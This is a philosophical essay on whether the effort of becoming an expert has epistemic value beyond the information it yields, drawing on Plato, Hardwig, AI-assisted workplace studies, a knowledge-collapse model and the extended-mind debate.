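# Does the effort of becoming an expert have epistemic value beyond the information it yields?

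## The question and the terms needed to state it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and why it is worth having. Something has epistemic value if it is valuable from the standpoint of knowing and understanding, leaving aside money, status and pleasure. Most of the debate about epistemic value concerns the results of inquiry, such as true beliefs, knowledge and understanding. A smaller literature in epistemology, ethics and psychology concerns whether the work that produces those results has any value apart from them. The question has become more practical now that search engines and AI models can give many people an expert's answer without an expert's training.

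A physician with ten years of training and a layperson with an excellent reference tool, such as a well-edited handbook or an AI model, see the same patient. The patient tells each of them about months of tiredness, some weight gain, and feeling cold in warm rooms. Both see the same blood test and correctly conclude that the patient has an underactive thyroid. What, if anything, does the physician have that the layperson lacks? If she has something, does any of its value come from the effort she put into her training?

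Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) contains an ancestor of this question. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larisa with a man who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. They would be equally good guides, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above right opinion. Socrates replies that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless fastened. He says that such opinions slip out of the mind until reasoning about causes ties them down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* records the worry that a dogmatist can cling to an unsupported belief more firmly than a knower who stays open to evidence. Philosophers still argue about why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, which is called the Meno problem. They also argue about a modern relative, the swamping problem, which is the suspicion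 that a belief's good origins add no value once the belief is true.

### What the physician might have

The layperson is better placed than the man with the right opinion about the road to Larisa, because the layperson isn't guessing. To see how much better, it helps to distinguish several things that people ordinarily call "knowing medicine".

Information is true content that people can state, store and pass on. An example is the fact that an underactive thyroid can cause tiredness, weight gain and sensitivity to cold. The physician remembers this fact, while the layperson has access to it, meaning he can obtain it reliably and quickly when he wants it.

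Knowledge is more than true belief, though philosophers disagree about what to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steve, who believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their pinstriped uniforms, and Yolanda, who believes it because she knows their statistics. Steve is right, but few people would say that he knows. As a rough definition, knowledge is a true belief that its holder has on good grounds or from a reliable source, and that isn't true merely by luck. The physician knows that the patient has an underactive thyroid. On the ordinary view, the layperson also knows this once he has read a trustworthy answer and believed it. He has learned it by testimony, which is what philosophers call learning something by being told it, whether by a person, a text or a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*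 points out that if people could not gain knowledge this way, they would know much less than they seem to.

Understanding is a grasp of how facts are related, and a person shows it by explaining, inferring and handling new cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts it with the state of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but may understand very little. The physician understands why the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, normally releases more thyroid-stimulating hormone when the thyroid fails. If both glands' hormone readings were low, she would suspect the pituitary instead. Understanding comes in degrees, and the layperson may well have some. Its object can be one fact (why this patient feels cold) or a whole subject (how hormones regulate the body).

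Skill is a trained ability to do something well, whether or not one can explain how. The physician can find a slight swelling of the thyroid with her fingertips, but the layperson could not gain that skill just by reading a page of instructions. In an argument reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give a musical example. A skilled guitarist tells an amateur how to play a tricky riff, and the amateur now knows that this is the way to play it. He is better off for knowing this, but he would be even better off if he could play it.

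In Kant's classic definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, judgement is the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. More rules cannot replace this capacity entirely, because someone would have to apply those too. A wider sense suits medicine better, namely the ability to reach good conclusions in cases that no stated rule settles. For example, a physician needs judgement to decide whether to treat or wait when a patient is eighty-five, has a weak heart and has a blood test only slightly out of range.

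Expertise is the combination of knowledge, understanding, skill and judgement that training in a field produces, and the mix varies. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) distinguishes experts who have exceptional knowledge, such as physicists and art historians, from experts who have exceptional abilities, such as surgeons and violinists, and adds that some expertise lies in perceiving. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva argues that being well informed is not enough. Someone who has taken one college chemistry course has more true beliefs about chemistry than most people but is not an expert. Deeper understanding is not enough either, because a layperson might get it from careful reading. Fileva argues that an expert must also be able to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's testimony, as a pathologist can by examining tissue herself.

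By that standard the layperson is not an expert, however good his tool is. But that standard mostly concerns what he and the physician could do for the next patient, or when the tool is wrong. It leaves open whether the physician is better off with respect to the diagnosis they share, and whether it matters that her training was hard.

### Effort, time, talent and difficulty

Effort is mental exertion that feels burdensome to the person who makes it. *Effort and Achievement* (von Kriegstein, 2017) uses an example to separate it from both time and talent. Billy and Liz are equally gifted at mathematics. They sit the same test, concentrate for the same fifteen minutes and both score 90%. Billy loves mathematics and starts eagerly, while Liz keeps wanting to think about the novel she is reading. Only Liz is exhausted afterwards.

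Von Kriegstein's own explanation is that effort consists in devoting limited inner resources to a task, and that Liz had two tasks, taking the test and resisting the temptation. On that account Billy also made an effort, even if it didn't feel like one. Bermúdez and Massin, in *Efforts and their Feelings*, likewise distinguish an effort from the feeling of effort, as one would distinguish a stone from the feeling of a stone. They have a point, but this report deliberately uses the narrower notion of "exertion that feels costly", because learning medicine clearly takes mental activity and the question is whether it must also involve exertion of this kind.

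Psychologists disagree about how unpleasant mental effort is. David, Vassena and Bijleveld pooled 170 studies in 2024 and found that the tasks people rated as more mentally effortful were, very consistently, also the ones they found more frustrating (a coefficient of 0.85). They took this as evidence that mental effort is inherently aversive. Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026), call that conclusion premature. An association across tasks is compatible with some people enjoying hard thinking.

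Effort can also be counted in absolute terms or as a share of what a person can give. Von Kriegstein imagines a rich donor who gives 31 million dollars, 1 per cent of his fortune, and a poor donor who gives 2,500 dollars, half of everything he owns. The rich donor makes the larger financial effort in absolute terms but the smaller one relative to his means. Similarly, a gifted student working at half capacity might put in more effort in absolute terms than a struggling student who is giving everything.

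Difficulty is how much effort or skill a task demands, either of a given person or of people in general. It can differ from the effort that someone actually makes. Douglas Portmore, quoted by von Kriegstein (2019), says that doing very simple sums on paper takes more effort than using a calculator but is only more tedious, not more difficult. Conversely, a skilled person can do a difficult task with little effort. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices without strain, though they remained extremely difficult for nearly everyone else. Von Kriegstein's *On Being Difficult* adds the example of Olympic diving, where the ranking of dives by difficulty matches the skill they demand much better than it matches physical exertion. Like the caprices, the thyroid diagnosis is hard for people in general, but it is easy for this physician after ten years, and for the layperson as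 long as he has his tool.

### Three claims about effort

People who defend hard study tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

The causal claim is that people in fact need effort to gain understanding and skill, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026), a paper on unintended harms of AI in education, states a strong version of the claim, that mental struggle, even if uncomfortable, is essential for deep understanding, long-term retention and knowledge that transfers to new problems. This can be true even if some effort is useless. The paper also acknowledges that cognitive offloading, handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person, can support learning when it frees the learner for deeper reflection.

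The agency claim is that a truth someone reaches by their own work is better, for them as a knower, than the same truth supplied by somebody else. Ernest Sosa defends a view of this kind in *The Place of Truth in Epistemology* (2003): "We prefer truth whose presence is the work of our intellect". Edidin, in *Epistemic Agency and the Value of Knowledge and Belief*, offers the reason that people value exercising their agency in connection with outcomes they value, and true belief is one such outcome. *The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods*, named after the finding that people put a higher value on furniture they have assembled themselves, goes further. It argues that a person may rationally prefer to have fewer true beliefs overall if more of them come from their own intellectual labour. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, applies an account by the philosopher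 Catherine Elgin and concludes that a system which hands over a verified answer, however accurate, replaces the user's agency instead of supporting it.

The difficulty claim is that the hardness of the work itself adds value. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that difficulty makes achievements valuable, because the will is a characteristic human capacity and exercising it is good in itself. A review of Bradford's book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an achievement as competently bringing something about in the face of marked difficulty. Bradford's argument covers works of art and cures for cancer alike. Showing that difficulty adds specifically epistemic value would take a further step.

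Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that nobody becomes a good diagnostician without years of strain, but that good diagnosticians are equally well off as knowers however they got there. Then only the causal claim is true, and the effort would be necessary but not desirable in itself.

Or suppose a student finds medicine easy. She works out each diagnosis from the evidence and gets it right without strain. If such people exist, the causal claim doesn't hold for everyone. The agency claim could still be true, because her conclusions are her own work. The difficulty claim could be false, if her conclusions are no less valuable for having come easily.

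The difficulty claim can also be true on its own, though this is the hardest case to picture. Suppose the layperson's only reference is a badly written manual in a language he half knows. He spends a weekend decoding one page and then believes it purely on the manual's authority. He has worked hard to understand what the page says but has done nothing to establish that it is true. If the difficulty claim is true and the agency claim false, he has gained something that the talented student missed, even though a clear manual would have given him the same information in five minutes.

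### Holding the end state fixed

The causal claim, if true, makes effort valuable as a means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing has instrumental value if and only if it brings about something else that is valuable, and final value if and only if it is valuable for its own sake. Money has only instrumental value, while health has both kinds. Hardly anyone would deny that a physician's training has instrumental value, so the contested question is whether her effort has some epistemic value beyond the value of what it produced.

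One way to find out is to compare two people with the same end state but different histories, and ask whether anything of epistemic value differs. Two physicians, for example, might be alike today in what they know, how well they understand it, what they can do and how well they judge. One trained for ten years, while the other was untrained yesterday and acquired all of this overnight through a hypothetical process that took no effort. If the causal claim is true, someone like the second physician may never exist, but the comparison doesn't require it.

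The comparison between the two physicians works only if enough is held fixed. *The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods* describes a similar case, in which an Einstein-like thinker patiently explains everything to an assistant, who by stipulation ends up holding all the same truths and understanding them just as well. The paper concludes that the thinker is still better off epistemically. That may be right, but the thinker can also make the next discovery, and nothing in the description suggests that the assistant can. Some of the apparent difference in value could come from that difference in ability, so the two physicians have to match in skill and judgement as well. Their beliefs about their own pasts will still differ, since the physician who woke up trained either lacks memories of medical school or has false ones, but that difference shouldn't count.

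The definition of "end state" could also decide the answer in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski treats knowing as a state that includes the source of the belief as well as the belief. On that view, two people with different histories are already in different states, so we can't vary their histories while holding the end state fixed. "End state" therefore has to mean what is true of the physicians now, and the origins of their beliefs have to count as history.

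Two things that are alike in themselves may still differ in value, so the answer isn't bound to be no. The standard example, again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake and above a perfect replica, although the two differ only in who once owned them. If one accepts the example, and not all philosophers do, final value can depend on history. Beliefs may or may not be like dresses in this respect. Any extra value might also be small, and it would count in favour of the ten years without showing that they were worthwhile.

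Intuitions about a person who wakes up trained are probably not worth much by themselves, so it helps to add a case that could actually occur. Suppose another physician also trained for ten years and reasoned her own way through every case, but found all of it easy. If she is better off as a knower than the person who woke up trained, that favours the agency claim. If the physician who struggled is better off than she is, that favours the difficulty claim. If all three are equally well off, the epistemic value of the ten years lies entirely in what the training produced.

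## The argument that easy access makes expert training less necessary

If the epistemic value of a physician's ten years lies entirely in what they produced, a cheaper way to get the same product would make the ten years less necessary. Search engines and AI models look like a cheaper way to people who think of expertise mainly as a store of information. Their argument goes like this:

1. Expert training is costly.
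2. Its main epistemic product is the possession of facts and procedures.
3. People can now obtain those facts and procedures on demand at little cost.
4. Reliable access to a fact or procedure serves a knower as well as possessing it.
5. So expert training is less necessary than it used to be.

The conclusion is only that expert training is less necessary, not that it is useless. This could mean that any one person has less need to train or that a society needs fewer trained people. The first could be true without the second, just as a household can sensibly rely on a volunteer fire brigade without joining it, even though there would be no brigade if every household did the same.

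### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is easy to accept. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, while predicting on a podcast that robots would outnumber surgeons within three years, complained that "it takes a super long time to learn to be a good doctor". In research, the effort required also seems to be rising. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by training for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Jones tested the idea on records of individual inventors and found that, over time, they were older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

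Jones's findings support premise 1 more than they support the argument as a whole. Published facts became easier to find over the twentieth century, yet the burden still rose. The volume of facts may have outgrown the tools for finding them, or looking things up may never have been what took researchers so long.

Premise 2 requires that facts and procedures account for most of the difference between the physician and the layperson. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, seems to think they do, at least in medicine. In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore (2025) quotes him as telling Business Insider that what students learn in medical school is "so outdated and based on memorization". The educational researcher Punya Mishra objects to the general idea that knowledge consists only of looking up facts and connecting them, without any theoretical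 framework or serious intellectual work.

Premise 3 is true only if the layperson can get the right fact for the case in front of him, which requires knowing what to ask and being able to trust the answer. With a handbook, he gets general facts about the thyroid and must apply them himself. An AI model can also apply them to this patient's symptoms and blood test, so premise 3 is much more plausible now than when people had only handbooks and search engines.

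Premise 4 is the most philosophically important. It is true only if having access to information serves a knower as well as possessing it does, not just adequately.

### Mitra on knowing and Tarifi on degrees

Sugata Mitra, in his talk *Build a School in the Cloud* (2013), asked whether humanity might be heading for a future in which "knowing is obsolete", because anyone could find out what they needed to know in two minutes. He credited the question to Nicholas Negroponte. He has since complained to Tes, a British education magazine, that people misread him as saying that knowledge is obsolete. He opposes spending twelve years filling children's heads with things they might need one day, an education he thinks only Robinson Crusoe could have used. David Didau, a critic, quotes him as saying that "putting knowledge in your head" has become obsolete.

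This version is more reasonable than the slogan, since most adults have forgotten much of what they learned at school and don't miss it. But it also depends on premise 4, which Mitra's best-known evidence doesn't support. Mitra describes giving Tamil-speaking children in a southern Indian village computers loaded with English material about DNA replication, but no teacher. The children scored zero on a test at first and 30 per cent after two months. They reached 50 per cent after another two months, during which a young accountant with no science background stood behind them and offered encouragement. Mitra says this equalled the score at a private school in New Delhi with a trained biotechnology teacher.

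A talk leaves out most of what one would want to know about such an experiment. Even if the scores are right, they suggest that children can learn without a teacher, not that they don't need to learn. The test measured what the children knew, and learning it took them longer than two minutes, since they told Mitra that they had looked at the screens every day.

Tarifi's advice to young people is blunter. He told Fore that "higher education as we know it is on the verge of becoming obsolete" and that young people should work on connecting with others and with themselves. He also thinks that medical and law degrees take so long that AI will have advanced by the time a student graduates. Tarifi and Musk are making a different argument from the one in the numbered premises. They predict that machines will do the expert's job, in which case neither the physician nor the layperson would make the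 diagnosis. A degree could then be a poor investment even if it gave the graduate a far better understanding than someone without one.

### Hardwig's case for relying on experts

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) provides the best support for premise 4. Hardwig, a philosopher, begins by listing many things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

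Hardwig argues that a layperson has good reasons to believe what an expert says if he has good reasons to believe that she has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that she has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thinks this is enough even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry himself and can't assess, or perhaps even understand, the expert's evidence. Otherwise, he says, we would have to accept the paradox that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

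Hardwig goes further and argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A person who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. More work wouldn't always help. He recalls his losing struggle with first-year calculus and suspects he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity, however much time and effort he put in.

If this is right, the layperson who accepts a diagnosis from a trustworthy source is doing what a rational person in his position should do. There is a wrinkle, because Hardwig adds in a footnote that a patient should not read up on his problem and then make his own diagnosis. His argument therefore helps a layperson who asks a reliable AI model and believes it more than one who leafs through a handbook and draws his own conclusions. (It also requires good reasons to think that the AI model's answer rests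 on proper inquiry, by somebody or something.)

But Hardwig doesn't establish premise 4 as it stands. He shows that access can make a layperson's belief rational and perhaps turn it into knowledge, which may be all the layperson wants, but he doesn't show that the layperson is then as well off as the expert. He calls the layperson the expert's epistemic inferior, and his whole case for deferring to the expert rests on her being better placed to judge.

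### Evidence from customer support

Some evidence suggests that access can substitute for experience. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) put the improvement for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent.

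We would expect this pattern if much of the experienced agents' expertise was information that a machine could pass on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of the more skilled workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best-performing support agents, which fits the small drop in quality among the top agents.

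I would be wary of carrying the result over to medicine.

Solving a customer's problem usually takes much less training than diagnosing a patient, and a 34 per cent improvement doesn't mean the novices caught up with the experts. The assistant could also pass on answers only because more skilled workers had already worked them out.

### From each person to everyone

Hardwig's main example, a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, shows why that last point matters. The paper measured how often a beam of photons produced what physicists call charmed particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five groups to go through 2.5 million pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the others had arrived at a given number in the paper,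 which fits Hardwig's claim that experts are laypeople within their own field much of the time.

This is a strong argument for dividing up intellectual labour, but the people who divided it here were all trained. Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody in the chain has looked at the pictures, the rest have nothing to rely on. One person can skip the training because someone else has done it. This is true whether each member of such a team knows the result "vicariously" or only the team as a whole knows it, a question Hardwig leaves open.

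So easy access may make expert training less necessary for any one person without making it less necessary for people as a group. How badly the argument fails for the group depends on whether enough people would still train, or at least still learn, if access became very good.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, try to answer this with a mathematical model in which a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how diseases work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns the case at hand. Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, but having both is worth more than having general knowledge alone.

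People gain context-specific knowledge through effort, and that effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from getting her own system working again. If she also publishes the solution, she helps many other engineers but gains little herself. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to work.

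In the model, AI gives context-specific recommendations but doesn't add to general knowledge. The better its recommendations, the less people gain by working things out themselves, so they make less effort. They are better off at first, because they get good decisions for less work. But they also add less to the shared stock of general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. The next generation inherits less of it, which makes context-specific knowledge less useful, so they have even less reason to make an effort.

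The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when people's best guesses tend to be close to the truth. If X is the precision of general knowledge today, its precision in the next period is

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X + λNe)]

where e is each person's effort, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Effort pushes X up and change pushes it down.

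The decline feeds on itself if the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent, is above 4. Suppose general knowledge is already scarce and people are making just enough effort to maintain it. If the stock of knowledge then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was, because a society with less knowledge loses less of it when the world changes. The reward for effort also falls, by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to half its earlier level, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to about 18 per cent, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking.

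When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps a good deal of it, while in one that starts with too little, general knowledge declines towards zero. If the accuracy is above the threshold, general knowledge declines towards zero in every society, wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. Even very accurate recommendations are then useless, because context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

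### When collapse does not follow

If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, and even a small stock of general knowledge grows back. Better AI still lowers the level at which that stock settles, and the benefit to society shrinks towards zero as accuracy increases without limit. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity.

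Acemoglu and colleagues mention that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic. This is a problem for the argument that easy access justifies shortening that training. In their model, access does the most damage where nothing sustains effort, and a training requirement helps sustain it.

In the model, pooling knowledge more widely always makes people better off. It also raises the accuracy that a society can tolerate before collapse, but only slowly. For very large groups, doubling that accuracy requires roughly squaring the number of people who pool what they learn. AI might do some of this pooling, and if it did so well enough, the result might not hold. But Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one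 makes learning worse in at least one respect.

The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge looks weak, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* lists it among the model's faults. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. When they add AI discoveries to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate recommendations still reduce it unless AI discoveries fully replace human effort.

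A further assumption seems to me more doubtful than any of these.

In the model, general knowledge comes only as a by-product of people solving their own problems. But much of what a handbook contains about the thyroid came from researchers whose job was to find it out, and an AI's recommendations to patients wouldn't remove their reasons for making the effort. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which private effort and contributions to general knowledge are less tightly linked. The weaker the link, the more elastic effort has to be for the trap to exist, and their results no longer apply if there is no link.

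The by-product explanation fits some settings better than others. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reviews evidence that public knowledge sharing has fallen by 25 per cent on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that attributes the decline to people asking AI instead. This supports one step of the mechanism, in which people contribute less when they can get answers privately, but it doesn't show that programmers as a group now know less.

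The model also leaves out training as most people would understand it. Everyone in it lives for one period, so nobody spends ten years becoming an expert and then thirty years using and teaching what she learned. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations to the model would change its main results about stability. Effort matters in the model only because it yields information, so nobody in it would be worse off if the same information arrived without effort.

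### Experts with better tools, and novices who never become experts

The economist David Autor gives a different reason for doubting the conclusion. According to *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a 2026 response in Issues in Science and Technology to a podcast interview with him, Autor thinks AI may make routine knowledge work less valuable, but high-level judgement and leadership will remain essential. He has also argued that advancing technology increases the need for people with both. If an AI model handled all the straightforward thyroid cases, the physician would spend her day on patients like the eighty-five-year-old with a weak heart and a borderline test, for whom she needs more of her training. Premise 3 would be true, and easy access to facts would make the rest of her expertise more valuable.

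How long this remains true depends on how long AI models are worse than experts at the difficult cases. Autor could also be right and society could still need fewer experts, if each expert can now handle the hard cases from a much larger population.

In the response, two researchers at Queen's University in Ontario agree with Autor that experts are needed but worry about where they will come from. Junior professionals used to develop judgement by struggling with methods, data and cases. If AI does that work, they can produce impressive results without developing the judgement, and the tools that help them perform like experts "make them less likely to become experts". Careful learners may even lose out, because employers often promote people on early output, such as publications in academia or briefs in law. The researchers would like to see more oral examinations and other assessments that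 require people to show their reasoning.

They offer this as an argument and report no new data. By contrast, the customer-support study *Generative AI at Work* found evidence that the assistant helped agents learn and improved their English. But an agent can learn a good reply by seeing it suggested many times, and it is less clear that a junior doctor can learn judgement that way. If she can't, the loss will take years to show up, because the tools can still draw on people who trained without them.

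## Whether having access to a fact amounts to knowing it

According to premise 4, reliable access to a fact serves a knower as well as possessing it does. The boldest defense of this claim is that access and possession are the same, so anyone with reliable access to a fact already knows it.

On the ordinary view, a layperson who has read a fact in a trustworthy handbook knows it by testimony. The dispute is about whether he also knows it before he opens the handbook and months later, when he has forgotten what he read, or whether at those times he only knows where to find it.

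### An aviary and a dinner party

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it. A man who has bought a cloak but isn't wearing it possesses the cloak but doesn't, in Socrates' sense, have it. Similarly, a man who catches wild birds and keeps them in an aviary possesses them all, but has one only when he takes hold of it. Socrates then imagines an aviary in each person's soul, which is empty in childhood and later fills with birds that are pieces of knowledge. Learning something is a first hunt, which puts a bird in the aviary. Calling it to mind is a second hunt, for a bird the person already owns.

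On this picture, people know many things they aren't thinking about, because owning the bird is enough for knowledge. Most philosophers would still agree that people have such knowledge. But if knowing a fact only requires being able to retrieve it, one may wonder why the aviary has to be in the soul. A handbook seems to qualify too, since its reader can retrieve facts that someone else put there.

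Socrates uses the aviary to explain how people make mistakes, not to raise this question. Someone who takes eleven for twelve has caught the wrong piece of knowledge, like a man who grabs a ringdove instead of a pigeon. Socrates soon drops the explanation, because a person holding a piece of knowledge should be able to tell what it is. If he needs more knowledge to tell his birds apart, he will need a second aviary to keep it in, and the same problem arises there. A layperson with a medical handbook has a more ordinary version of this problem, because he needs to know some medicine to tell the right page from the hundreds of wrong ones.

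Some four centuries later, the Roman philosopher Seneca told the story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man whose aviary consisted of other people. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam, but he wanted to seem learned. He bought one slave who knew Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of the nine lyric poets. When he couldn't find slaves who already knew the poems, he had them trained. At dinner he kept them at the foot of his couch and asked them for verses to repeat to his guests, but he often broke down in the middle of a word. He nevertheless believed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew.

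The slaves had cost 100,000 sesterces each, and a hanger-on named Satellius Quadratus pointed out that the same number of bookcases would have cost less. He also advised Sabinus, who was pale and frail, to take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, Satellius told him to consider how many healthy slaves he had.

The wrestling joke relies on the fact that nobody can become strong by owning strong people. It is a good argument against Sabinus only if knowing a poem is like being strong. But one man can pass a line of Homer to another in a few seconds, and he can't pass on strength that way. The joke therefore works better against someone who claims his slaves' skills than against someone who claims their information. Seneca tells the story in a letter about becoming virtuous, a task that "cannot be delegated to someone else", and he allows that others can help with literary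 work. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, goes further and makes Sabinus his hero, because he thinks Sabinus's mistake was smaller than it looks.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the modern case for something like Sabinus's belief. They defend extended cognition, the view that tools outside the head can be parts of a person's mind.

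Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which a player has to turn falling shapes so that they fit into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. If the implant's work would count as part of her thinking, they see no good reason why the computer's shouldn't. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily count it as such if it happened in the head.

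The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind.
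2. What makes this a belief is what it does. Together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains why she walks to 53rd Street.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same thing for Otto.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the head makes no difference in itself.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. To support it, Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inwards, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only that notebook entry explains why.

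According to reliabilism, a widely held theory, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process forms or sustains it. Pedersen and Bjerring point out in *Extended knowledge overextended?* that if Otto has a true belief about the address, then on this theory he knows it, assuming he mostly copies his facts from reliable sources.

Not every source of information can play this part. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant, that information is easily available, and he trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though they aren't sure belief always requires this. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably lack several of these features, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them.

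Many laypeople now carry an AI model on their phones and ask it about everything. Such a person meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto does. If he is sensible, though, he won't fully meet the third, because he will check an answer that sounds odd. Strangely, the more carefully he treats the answers, the weaker his claim to have known them all along, so a gullible user of the same AI model could count as knowing more than he does. He also fails the fourth condition, because he has never seen most of the answers he could get.

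In *A Partial Defense of Extended Knowledge*, Brogaard (2014) objects to the third step of the argument. Otto has to stop what he is doing to look in the notebook, but Inga doesn't. Brogaard thinks the best explanation is that Inga remembers where the museum is, while Otto remembers only where to look. He learns the address again each time he reads it, so he has no belief about it beforehand. She thinks the same is true of someone who looks up the address on an iPhone.

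Clark and Chalmers had anticipated part of this. They describe Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and who may be slower to recall the address but clearly believes it. So a delay doesn't show that the belief was missing. It is harder to say how an unusual way of remembering differs from a quick way of relearning. Brogaard's description of Otto is at least the more natural one, but Clark and Chalmers ask readers to accept a less natural description in exchange for a simpler theory of belief.

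### Knowing a fact or knowing where to find it

Wheeler doesn't try to settle this. He imagines someone who remembers how to get certain facts from a device but doesn't remember the facts, and asks what she knows before she looks. If her cognition is extended, the device is part of her mind, so she already knows the facts stored in it. If her cognition is only embedded, she depends on the device, perhaps heavily, but all her thinking happens in her brain, so she knows only how to find the facts.

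As Wheeler says, people aren't conscious of most of what they remember, so not being conscious of facts until they appear on a screen doesn't rule out knowing them. Whether access amounts to knowledge therefore depends on where a mind ends, and philosophers have disagreed about that for nearly thirty years.

Wheeler also asks what makes the work of a tool count as the user's own. Many philosophers think that a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right, which requires that she used her own cognitive abilities properly. Sabinus thought that he got the credit for what his slaves knew because he owned them. Wheeler agrees that credit depends on ownership, but he has a different kind in mind. On his account, a resource belongs to a person's mind if it works together with the rest of that mind in the right way, which he calls functional integration. He leaves open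 what the right way is. Sabinus kept breaking down in the middle of a word, so his slaves probably wouldn't have met the condition on any account of it.

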